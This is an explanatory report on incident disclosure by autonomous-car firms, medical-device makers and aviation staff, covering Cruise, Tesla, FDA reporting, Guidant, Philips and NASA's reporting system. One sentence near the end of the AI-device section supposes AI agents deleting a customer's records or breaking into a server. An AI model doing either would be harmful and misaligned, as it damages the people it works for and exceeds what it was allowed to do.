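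NHTSA learned of the dragging from video, which recorded it regardless of what Cruise's staff chose to mention. But Cruise also made shorter versions, including a four-second one that didn't show its own car, and decided which version each audience saw. A regulator that receives the original recording can rewatch it and ask about the end, which officials on a video call with a bad connection couldn't do.

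Cruise's selective disclosure failed because others revealed what it had left out. After the city's officials saw the full video, Aaron Peskin, a local politician, told Forbes that the car had dragged the woman. Forbes asked Cruise for comment on 5 October, got no answer and published the story the next day. The DMV also learned of the dragging from another government agency. NHTSA investigated four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians, two of which it knew about only from social media. Cruise may not have had to report those two, since the order covers crashes and not near misses.

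### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla's crash reports. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had delayed the reports, and that it had since fixed the problem.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists about 120 potentially late crash reports. Tesla filed some of them several months or more after the crash. NHTSA asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash, and whether faulty communication equipment in the cars had contributed to any delay. It also asked about allegations that Tesla never reported some crashes that customers had told it about. NHTSA did not conclude in the letter that Tesla had broken the rules.

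Tesla's explanation is plausible. A broken data feed would delay many reports at once, and a company that wanted to hide crashes would have little reason to report them later in a batch. However, the deadline starts when the company learns of a crash, so a company whose systems fail to detect crashes gets more time, which creates the same incentive not to look described in the second section. NHTSA therefore also asked how Tesla detects failures in its own reporting systems. An outage that lasted months because nobody had set up an alarm would be careless, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

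### Tesla's redacted reports

For most of a year, Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold the written description of every crash involving its robotaxis. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, it was the only operator of automated cars to do so. Tesla argued that publishing the descriptions would harm it financially, because competitors could use them to judge its progress. The regulator could read them, but the public couldn't. Concern about either trade secrets or reputation could explain why Tesla wanted this.

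In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 descriptions. In seven of the crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the Tesla hit a stationary object such as a kerb, a pole or a parked truck. The other two involved a reversing car and a dog. These are Tesla's own accounts. They contain little that would help a competitor, and rivals such as Waymo and Zoox were already publishing similar ones, so trade secrets seem a weak reason for withholding them.

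Many of the descriptions favour Tesla, so fear of embarrassment also seems an odd reason to withhold them. But in two of the crashes, remote operators took over stuck cars and drove one into a fence and the other into a construction barricade. If Tesla had released only the flattering descriptions, readers would have assumed the worst about the rest, as Grossman argued buyers do when a seller stays silent. Withholding all 17 kept the embarrassing ones from standing out, though people could still suspect that every crash was Tesla's fault. Tesla may also have had a general policy of secrecy and not considered crashes individually.

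Tesla has become only somewhat more open since then. Electrek (2026) reported in July that a field in Tesla's report on a Houston crash identified a remote operator as the driver. But Tesla doesn't publish how often remote operators take over, so outsiders can't tell whether three such crashes is a lot. In a separate analysis, Electrek found that Tesla still withholds the descriptions in 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

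NHTSA can still act on crash details that companies keep from the public. In October 2024, crash reports led it to investigate whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, could detect when poor visibility was affecting its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. Reporting to a regulator can therefore expose a possible defect, as long as the regulator reads the reports and follows up.

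### Why the most crashes doesn't mean the worst cars

Tesla can fairly object to being compared with other companies by crash counts. In the first figures NHTSA released, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems. But Tesla had many cars on the road using such systems, and its cars automatically send crash data to the company. A manufacturer whose cars don't do this may learn of a crash only if a customer complains or sues. NHTSA cautions that readers need to understand the data's limitations to interpret it accurately.

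The table shows two invented companies, one of which has better sensors and drives ten times as far.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 1 million |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 20 |
| Share of crashes the company detects | 100% | 50% |
| Crashes reported | 100 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 10 | 20 |

A newspaper that counted reports would make Company A look ten times worse than Company B. Dividing by miles makes the two look equal, although B crashes twice as often. California's new requirement to report mileage will help people account for differences in miles driven, but not for crashes that companies fail to detect. As long as people judge companies by raw counts, a company has reason to detect fewer of its own crashes.

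### Is Waymo open because its results are good?

Waymo publishes more than the law requires. In 2020, before the federal order existed, it released data from 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, covering 18 actual collisions and 29 that, according to its simulations, would have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over. Including the simulated collisions made its record look worse and revealed near misses that no outsider could have counted.

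Since then Waymo has published regular comparisons between its cars and human drivers. In one covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, its researchers estimated that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparisons use crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA, so it can't easily leave out bad ones. Outsiders can also question its choice of human drivers for comparison.

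Good results surely make openness easier. A company whose cars crashed more often than human drivers would have little reason to publicise it. But good results don't guarantee openness, since Tesla kept its crash descriptions secret even though many of them were favourable. A company can also publish misleading figures. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter to NHTSA that said Tesla's safety data had "serious statistical problems".

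Waymo has been less open about how its cars work. In January 2022 it sued the DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret, including details of how it handles emergencies and analyses collisions. It argued that these were trade secrets, and a court blocked their release. Waymo's argument is more convincing than Tesla's, because such details could help a rival design its own system.

Waymo's openness also depends on what it chooses to measure. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. The cars hadn't hit anyone, so these events didn't belong in the federal crash reports or in Waymo's comparisons with human drivers. Waymo recalled its software that December, after the district compiled the evidence.

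## Does a legal duty to report work for medical devices?

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States have had to report harm since December 1984, so there are four decades of evidence on how they respond. The duty clearly produces reports. When reporting was voluntary, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 2,500 reports a year. In the first three years of the duty, it received about 18,000 a year, according to *Medical Devices*, a February 1989 report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Manufacturers now send more than a million a year. But a rising count doesn't show how many reports are missing, late or hidden from the public.

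### Who must report what

The table follows FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, and others the FDA designates | FDA | 5 working days |
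| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions, as above | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The rule on malfunctions covers many near misses. Suppose an infusion pump stops delivering a drug and a nurse notices in time. The manufacturer must report this if it finds out, but the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone.

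A manufacturer has 30 days to report, starting when it learns of information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have contributed to harm, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* A company therefore can't lawfully delay its report until it has finished investigating. To make early reporting less risky, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event, and the company may deny that the report is an admission.

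This protects manufacturers much less than the immunity some pilots get for reporting their mistakes. The report can still become public, and a patient's lawyer can read it. MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* quotes a manufacturer that adds its own disclaimer to reports and complains that the rules make it decide before it has analysed the returned product.

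Most reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them, according to Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025). In March 2026 the FDA launched a new system to replace MAUDE and its other databases. The launch didn't change what companies must report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). But Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS* warns companies that the system gives plaintiffs' experts a new way to search the reports, so it may increase companies' fear of lawsuits.

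### What hospitals leave out

The often-quoted figure that the FDA hears about fewer than 1% of device problems comes from GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986). Auditors asked staff at a national sample of hospitals about their most significant problems with ten kinds of device, including heart valves and infusion pumps. They then followed each report from one organisation to the next.

In *Medical Devices*, Chelimsky (1987) told Congress that hospitals had reported about 51% of an estimated 1,175 problems to someone outside the hospital. Manufacturers' central files contained 12%, and the FDA's contained less than 1%. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem if it had injured a patient.

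These problems happened in 1984, and the manufacturers' duty to report began only in mid-December of that year, so the 1% figure measures voluntary reporting and is not evidence that mandatory reporting fails. Hospitals reported almost half the problems to no one outside. They passed on most of the others by word of mouth, often to a sales representative, and many reports got no further than a manufacturer's regional office.

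Congress extended the duty to report to hospitals in 1990. The Congressional Budget Office expected about 40,000 extra reports a year, but hospitals sent about 3,200, most of which the law hadn't required. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) also found that between 1992 and 1995, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths and hospitals reported 978.

The difference of 4,998 is only a rough guide to how many reports hospitals failed to send. Manufacturers had to pass on what health professionals told them even if they believed their device was not to blame, but hospitals had to report a death only if they thought a device had contributed to it. A doctor who had examined the patient could honestly have ruled the device out.

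#### Ignorance or fear?

In a 1993 survey of 468 medical facilities in three states, only 46% knew about the duty to report. When the FDA reviewed the written reporting procedures of 119 facilities, nine met its guidance. The problem lasted for decades. *FDA investigation finds underreporting of medical device problems* describes inspections of 17 hospitals where two well-known devices had harmed patients but the FDA had no matching report. Inspectors found that the hospitals weren't training staff properly. Because the FDA chose hospitals with missing reports, the inspections can't show how common the problem was.

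Fear of liability also mattered. FDA officials and representatives of the medical community told GAO that hospital staff worried about being blamed, particularly when someone had used a device wrongly. But US law generally keeps a hospital's own device reports out of private lawsuits, a stronger protection than manufacturers have. Legal protection evidently does little to encourage reporting by people who don't know that they have to report or that the law protects them. A hospital may also tell a patient about an error, as in the apology programmes described earlier, without thinking to tell the FDA.

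The FDA later recruited more than 350 hospitals and other facilities into a network called MedSun to overcome underreporting. According to figures on GAO's website, the FDA had been receiving 0.045 reports per hospital, while MedSun's members sent about 7.5 each a year. The members had joined by choice and could report minor problems too, so the gap exaggerates how many required reports were missing. Still, joining MedSun didn't change liability law, which suggests that recruiting and supporting hospitals can greatly increase reporting.

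Surveys also show a gap between how many health workers encounter device problems and how many report them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of health workers said they had encountered harm or a problem involving a device, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely, and not every event needed to be reported.

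### What manufacturers send late

Estimating how much manufacturers leave out is harder. GAO's audit *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. But the auditors couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the rules. As in Dye's model, a silent company might have been hiding something or might have had nothing to report.

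Late reporting is easier to measure, because manufacturers state when they learned of an event and the FDA records when the report arrives. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared these dates for 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

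| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

Another 15.5% of the reports had missing or invalid dates. The widely reported figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes these, although some may have arrived on time. Two thirds of the reports known to be late came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. A company might need a few extra weeks to check a complaint, but that can't easily explain a delay of more than six months.

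Reports of deaths were late least often, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were mainly delaying their most embarrassing news. Companies may hurry to report a death because it is serious, or because the family and the hospital already know about it. However, MedTech Dive points out that companies often label deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the figure for deaths may be too low. Less reassuringly, reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

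Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Becton Dickinson (BD), Medtronic and Abbott were among the companies with the most late reports. A few companies with bad systems, or a large backlog of old reports filed at once, can therefore make up most of the total.

BD says this happened to it. After an FDA inspection in March 2020, it searched two million service records dating back to 2018 and reported the events it found. It told MedTech Dive that these were not delayed reports of customer complaints. If that is right, many of BD's reports were late because it hadn't searched its records properly until a regulator made it do so. That also makes lateness a poor measure of candour, because if BD had never searched the records, it would have had fewer late reports and the FDA would have known less.

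Everhart and colleagues couldn't determine why manufacturers reported late. Their data also exclude events that manufacturers never reported, and contain only the dates that manufacturers chose to give.

### Guidant's defibrillators

In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a heart condition, died when his implanted defibrillator short-circuited. Its manufacturer, Guidant, had known since 2002 that the model could fail this way. It had corrected the design that year but kept selling older units from stock. Guidant told Oukrop's doctors that it knew of 25 other failures but refused to warn other doctors. Oukrop's doctors went to the New York Times, and Guidant wrote to doctors the day before the story appeared that May.

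Guidant's executives argued that a warning would do more harm than good, because about 26 of 26,000 devices had failed and surgery to replace a defibrillator can cause a dangerous infection. These are serious reasons not to replace every device, but they don't explain why Guidant kept selling the old units. The patients who received those units hadn't had their implant surgery yet, so their doctors could have chosen a corrected unit at no extra risk.

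Sales explain that decision better. Guidant would have had to scrap its stock, and doctors who lost confidence in the company could have implanted a competitor's device instead. Guidant had also agreed in December 2004 to sell itself to Johnson & Johnson for $25.4 billion. After the recalls, Johnson & Johnson cut its offer to $21.5 billion, although Guidant then found a higher bidder. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the decision, since Guidant later agreed to pay $240 million to settle patients' claims.

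In 2010 Guidant pleaded guilty to filing a false and misleading report with the FDA about the first model, and to failing to promptly tell the agency about a correction to two others. The judge rejected the first plea agreement because it didn't include probation, and accepted a revised one in 2011. Guidant paid $296 million. The plea establishes that Guidant misled the FDA, but not whether it did so to protect sales, avoid lawsuits or keep the agency from intervening.

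The duty to report did give the FDA some of the facts. The New York Times found that Guidant had sent the agency data on the short circuits in an annual report months before the public warning. The FDA treated such reports as confidential, so doctors couldn't read them.

#### An earlier case with a known total

In 2003, Guidant's subsidiary Endovascular Technologies pleaded guilty to concealing problems with a device for repairing weakened arteries. It had reported 172 malfunctions to the FDA, about 6% of the total, and left out 2,628. The unreported events included 12 deaths.

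The FDA learned of this after seven employees wrote to it anonymously in 2000. Without their letter, a researcher using the public database would have seen a company that reported 172 malfunctions and appeared to comply. Endovascular Technologies paid $92.4 million, but Guidant still stayed silent about its defibrillators for another two years.

### Philips's breathing machines

In June 2021 Philips began recalling sleep apnea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users might inhale particles or gases from it. The recall eventually covered more than 15 million machines. According to the FDA, Philips had linked only 30 reports to the foam between 2011 and April 2021, none of them involving an injury. In the following year the agency received more than 21,000 reports, including 124 reports of deaths.

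Much of the increase came from publicity. Patients who heard about the recall had a reason to connect an old illness with their machine, and lawyers were looking for clients. According to CSPI's *The FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous medical devices*, the FDA had received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the devices by 2025, but a report doesn't prove that the device caused the death.

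Publicity can't account for all the complaints, because Philips already had thousands of them before it notified the FDA, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica discovered. FDA inspectors who visited in 2021 found that Philips had corresponded with the foam's supplier about the problem as early as 2015. Philips has said that it assessed the complaints individually and acted in early 2021, when it understood how significant the problem was.

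Philips could have judged in good faith that a few black specks in a tube were unlikely to cause serious injury, in which case the law didn't require a report. Such a judgment becomes harder to believe as complaints accumulate and a company finds hazardous chemicals in its own tests. A company can also miss a pattern by looking at complaints one at a time, even if nobody wants to hide it.

Philips first mentioned the problem to investors on 26 April 2021, about two weeks after it launched a new sleep machine with different foam. An earlier warning would have left it with no replacement to sell. But developing a replacement takes time, and a company that had just discovered a fault might have good reasons to launch one quickly. The inspectors' evidence shows that people at Philips knew about the foam, but not that they kept quiet because they feared for the company's reputation, sales or position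 in court. Philips agreed in 2024 to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury claims, without admitting liability, so all three fears would have been reasonable.

### The reports that the FDA kept out of view

Companies sometimes reported events that the public still couldn't see. From the late 1990s, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-understood problems instead of a separate report on each event. These summaries went into an internal database, not the public MAUDE database. Companies still had to report deaths individually.

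In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million events this way since 2016. For example, MAUDE contained 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden database contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have greatly underestimated how many malfunctions had been reported. The FDA ended the programme within months and published the data, which covered about 5.7 million events since 1999.

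The FDA started the programme because it had a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports in the mid-1990s, and analysts learn little from thousands of near-identical reports. But it could have published the summaries. Since 2018 it has offered some manufacturers a different arrangement, in which they send quarterly malfunction summaries for the public database.

Under this programme, manufacturers sent the regulator huge numbers of reports that the public could not see. We would expect this if they feared publicity more than the regulator. But sending a summary is also much less work than sending 10,000 forms, and the law required the information either way. The programme therefore doesn't show how many of these events companies would have reported if the reports had been public.

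### A regulator that seldom punishes

Manufacturers and hospitals have had little reason to fear a penalty for reporting late. In 2009 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed how the FDA handled device reports. HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009) summarises the findings:

- In 2007 manufacturers filed only 54 of the urgent five-day reports, and 31% of those were late.
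- Hospitals and nursing homes sent 39% of their death and injury reports to the FDA late that year.
- FDA analysts read fewer than a third of reports within 30 days of receiving them, and less than half within 60.
- The FDA rarely acted on late reports. Analysts usually just phoned the manufacturer, and only when they noticed a pervasive problem.

The FDA's own records were also poor. Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient* reports that at least 526 facilities should have filed an annual summary for 2006, but the FDA could produce only 220 of these summaries. Nobody could tell whether the facilities had never sent the rest or the FDA had lost them.

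Some critics concluded that the FDA should require less reporting. FDA Law Blog's *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (2010) argued for dropping the duty to report malfunctions because the agency had rarely used the resulting "data warehouse". The blog belongs to a law firm that advises device companies, but it is fair to object to requiring reports that go unused. Still, malfunctions can warn of a danger before anyone dies, so a better remedy would be for the FDA to read the reports.

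The FDA can take stronger action. In 2015 it sent warning letters to manufacturers of duodenoscopes, instruments for examining the intestine that had spread drug-resistant infections, partly because the companies had failed to meet reporting requirements (Insurance Journal, 2016). Olympus, the largest of them, pleaded guilty in 2018 to failing to file required reports about infections and paid $85 million. But such prosecutions are rare and take years, so a manager who sends this month's reports late is much more likely to get a phone call than a huge penalty.

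Everhart and colleagues recommend more warning letters and follow-up enforcement. They also suggest that the FDA publish a list of manufacturers or devices with many late reports. Fear of bad publicity would then encourage reporting, since a company could stay off the list by reporting on time. But the FDA would need to treat companies like BD carefully, or it would punish them for searching their old records.

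### How the forms miss failures of AI

The FDA had authorised about 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 of them to reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. It found 943 reports, an average of little more than one per device. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports.

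These numbers don't show that the other devices are safe or that their manufacturers are hiding anything. Nobody knows how often each device is used, and Babic and colleagues suggest that the two companies with the most reports may simply be the most diligent. Even so, the numbers are small. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019 were for software-only products.

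The reports also lack basic facts. All 943 omitted where the event happened, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. Both matter for AI, which can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Sometimes the manufacturer tried to find out more, but the user stopped replying.

The forms can also make a device look worse than it is. Two reports recorded deaths among users of the glucose monitor, although the families either said the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was. Another company reported an injury after its heart test missed a patient's disease, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake. These companies reported events that made them look bad, even though the rules may not have required it.

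A bigger problem is that the forms record one event at a time, while AI often fails in ways that only appear across many patients. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 turn out to have it. The program is badly wrong, because about 80 should have had it. But a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no error to report, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy.

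The same is true of a program that slowly becomes less accurate as the patients change, or that makes more mistakes for one ethnic group than for another. Doctors who find a program useless may ignore it instead of reporting it. In all these cases, an honest manufacturer could comply with the law and the FDA would still not learn of the failure.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months when the training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially, and that they check performance across different groups of patients. This would make manufacturers look for problems that no patient or doctor could notice. Like any duty to disclose what a company finds, it would also give them more to lose by looking, unless the rules specify which checks they must run.

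The existing kind of form works better for some incidents involving AI agents, such as deleting a customer's records or breaking into a server, because the agent does something specific at a specific time. When a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in poor English, there is no such event, and a law that requires developers to report only individual incidents would probably not cover the problem.

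## Why do pilots report their own mistakes, and do airlines and manufacturers do the same?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

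Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for sharing such details with other airlines.

By another account, United did not keep the near miss to itself. *Safety through confidentiality*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, interviews Linda Connell, who used to run the reporting system created after the crash. Connell says United had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information". If so, the warning went no further than the FAA. Neither account suggests that United was protecting its reputation.

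### Why pilots wouldn't report to the FAA

The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975. It offered not to discipline people who promptly reported incidents, unless the incident involved a crime, an accident or recklessness. But pilots and others in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. AOPA says the programme received no reports in its first six months.

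Many pilots also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they contributed to its study of near collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). The pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports.

The FAA chose NASA, the US space agency, to collect the reports. NASA was already studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. It began accepting reports in April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

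The FAA had offered leniency before NASA took over, so pilots seem to have cared about who received their reports as well as whether they would be punished. Other things changed too, though. Pilots' and controllers' organisations now recommended the programme to their members, and Connell says that an FAA official insisted on making the immunity "really strong". Eisenbraun puts the increase in reports at about tenfold, which implies that the FAA's programme had received at least a few.

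### What happens to a report

NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it. In August 2026 the system's newsletter, NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), printed a report from a private pilot who had strayed half a mile into restricted airspace around Monterey, California, for about a minute. No controller had contacted the pilot about it. Under the rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA handles such a report as follows:

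1. The pilot submits it online, on paper or through an employer's reporting system.
2. NASA checks whether it describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. Analysts, who may phone the pilot for more details, look for hazards. NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It also removes other identifying details, so an airport may become "ZZZ".
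5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

Eisenbraun describes one such alert. A pilot flying towards Las Vegas at night was told to descend to 3,500 feet and then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind that NASA had received. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

The FAA can't use a pilot's report as evidence, but it may learn of the violation from radar or another witness. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the stamped receipt shows that they reported within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and doesn't reveal that the pilot is unqualified, and if the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

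This protection is useful mainly to pilots who think they might be caught. The Monterey pilot could reasonably have filed a report for that protection. But AOPA says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so many people must report for other reasons, such as to get a hazard fixed. The Monterey pilot also asked for a new radio transceiver on that stretch of coast.

The FAA's waiver doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own staff. In July 1987 a Delta plane strayed 60 miles off course over the Atlantic and passed about 30 feet from a Continental jumbo jet, with nearly 600 people aboard the two planes. Other pilots heard the crews arguing by radio about whether they could avoid reporting it, according to Time's *wrong track delta is blamed for a close call*. NASA's reporting system had been running for 11 years by then. But the Delta crew had apparently failed to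 double-check their position, and their employer could have punished them for that whatever the FAA did.

Many airlines have since joined the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the airline, the FAA and usually a union review employees' reports together and agree not to punish most honest mistakes. In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated that the agency's Aviation Safety Reporting System would receive about 126,000 reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines. For most of these reports, the employer already has the information, so NASA's confidentiality mainly keeps the reporter's name from the FAA and the public.

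Since 1976, NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In June 2026, it received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts. NASA says it has never broken its promise of confidentiality to the people who file reports.

### Does immunity produce more reports?

The FAA had tried immunity before 1975. It believed that many near collisions went unreported because pilots and controllers feared punishment. So from January 1968 it promised not to act against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if they had broken the rules. It would also keep their names from the public on request. Eisenbraun writes that when the FAA withdrew the immunity, the number of reports "fell dramatically" and the programme became useless.

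Immunity probably did increase reporting, but other changes make it hard to say by how much. The immunity had begun as part of a special study, so some pilots may have lost interest. From 1970, the FAA also introduced stricter traffic control around the busiest airports, which should have prevented some near collisions. Eisenbraun's account also comes from congressional testimony by people who wanted to keep the immunity in NASA's system. According to that account, the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, but FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971.

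#### The FAA narrows the deal

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the immunity for people who reported to NASA. One report then protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had dropped another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the immunity. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

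Pilots' groups replied that learning about hazards was worth tolerating these abuses. Congressman John Burton pointed out that about 28% of the cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time whether a report existed. In the end the FAA kept the immunity but limited it to the person who filed the report, and excluded people with a recent violation.

Pilots kept reporting after the change. NASA had been receiving just over 5,000 reports a year, and now receives about 25 times as many. Air traffic has grown much less than that, but much of the increase comes from electronic forms and from airlines forwarding reports. The narrower immunity may even have encouraged reporting, because a co-pilot could no longer rely on the captain's report for protection. For this reason, Eisenbraun predicted that NASA would receive more reports about each incident.

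#### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

Denmark went further in 2001, when it passed a law requiring aviation staff to report incidents and protecting those who reported them within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. Danish air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 a year before it.

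Flying in Denmark can't have become 60 times as dangerous in a year, so controllers must previously have left a lot unreported. The new law granted them immunity, made it an offence not to report, and assured them that their mistakes wouldn't appear in newspapers by exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests. Any of these provisions may have led them to report, and it is hard to tell which did. Controllers also had reason to make the law work, because theirs is a small profession in Denmark and its members had campaigned for the change.

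#### The European rule

The European Union adopted a similar combination in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report listed events, including many near misses, to their employer within 72 hours. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Staff can report other hazards voluntarily.

A government generally may not prosecute someone for an unintentional violation it knows about only because of a report, although national criminal law takes precedence. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and national databases must not contain their names. People lose the protection from punishment if they broke the rules deliberately or seriously disregarded an obvious risk.

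Switzerland applies the same regulation. Its aviation regulator, FOCA, handled 14,972 incident reports in 2025. The number has risen since 2019, and FOCA attributes the rise mainly to a better reporting culture. That explanation is plausible, but the number of reports alone can't confirm it.

### Why counting reports doesn't count events

The number of reports equals the number of events times the share that people report times the average number of reports per reported event. Suppose an airport has 100 near misses in one year, and 20 of them produce one report each. The next year it has 80 near misses, but pilots now report half of them, and both pilots file a report each time. Reports rise from 20 to 80 even though the airport has become safer.

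According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, air traffic controllers' share of the reports NASA receives rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after the FAA started a separate reporting programme for controllers that sent copies to NASA. Many of the extra reports were the result of this copying, so the increase does not by itself show that more incidents occurred.

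The FAA has also recorded more errors after making it easier to report them. It recorded 1,895 cases of planes flying too close together in the year to September 2011 and 4,394 in the following year. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* says the FAA attributed the increase to reporting without fear of punishment and to automatic detection at some sites. Government auditors were not convinced that these changes explained the whole increase, because recorded errors had also risen at centres that already used computers to detect them.

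Other counts have fallen. Pilots reported 568 near collisions to the FAA in 1980, 758 in 1985 and only 102 in 2011, according to the government table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*. Near collisions may really have become less common, because airliners began carrying equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. But reports to NASA rose greatly over the same period, so someone could conclude that flying had become safer or more dangerous depending on which agency's figures they used.

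Reports can also disappear after people file them. In 1981 the government fired about three quarters of the FAA's controllers for going on strike. The FAA then repeatedly cited falling numbers of near-collision reports as a sign that the system was still safe. A consumer group doubted this and obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions. According to Moore (1987) in *Aviation Safety*, the group found that many of them were missing from the FAA's database. The agency later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

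The FAA had a reputation to protect, and the missing reports made it look better. However, it had been entering reports into the database only after inspectors investigated them, and some never reached headquarters. Moore's account is therefore as consistent with a badly run database as with a cover-up. In either case, the public got the wrong number even though the pilots had filed their reports.

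One way to avoid these problems is to ask a random sample of pilots how many incidents they have experienced. NASA did this in the early 2000s, but a National Academies review found that many answers were implausibly high and that NASA's way of choosing pilots had biased the sample. Although NASA does not depend on ticket sales, in 2007 it refused to give the results to a journalist, arguing that they could damage public confidence in airlines and the airlines' commercial welfare. It released some of the data after an outcry.

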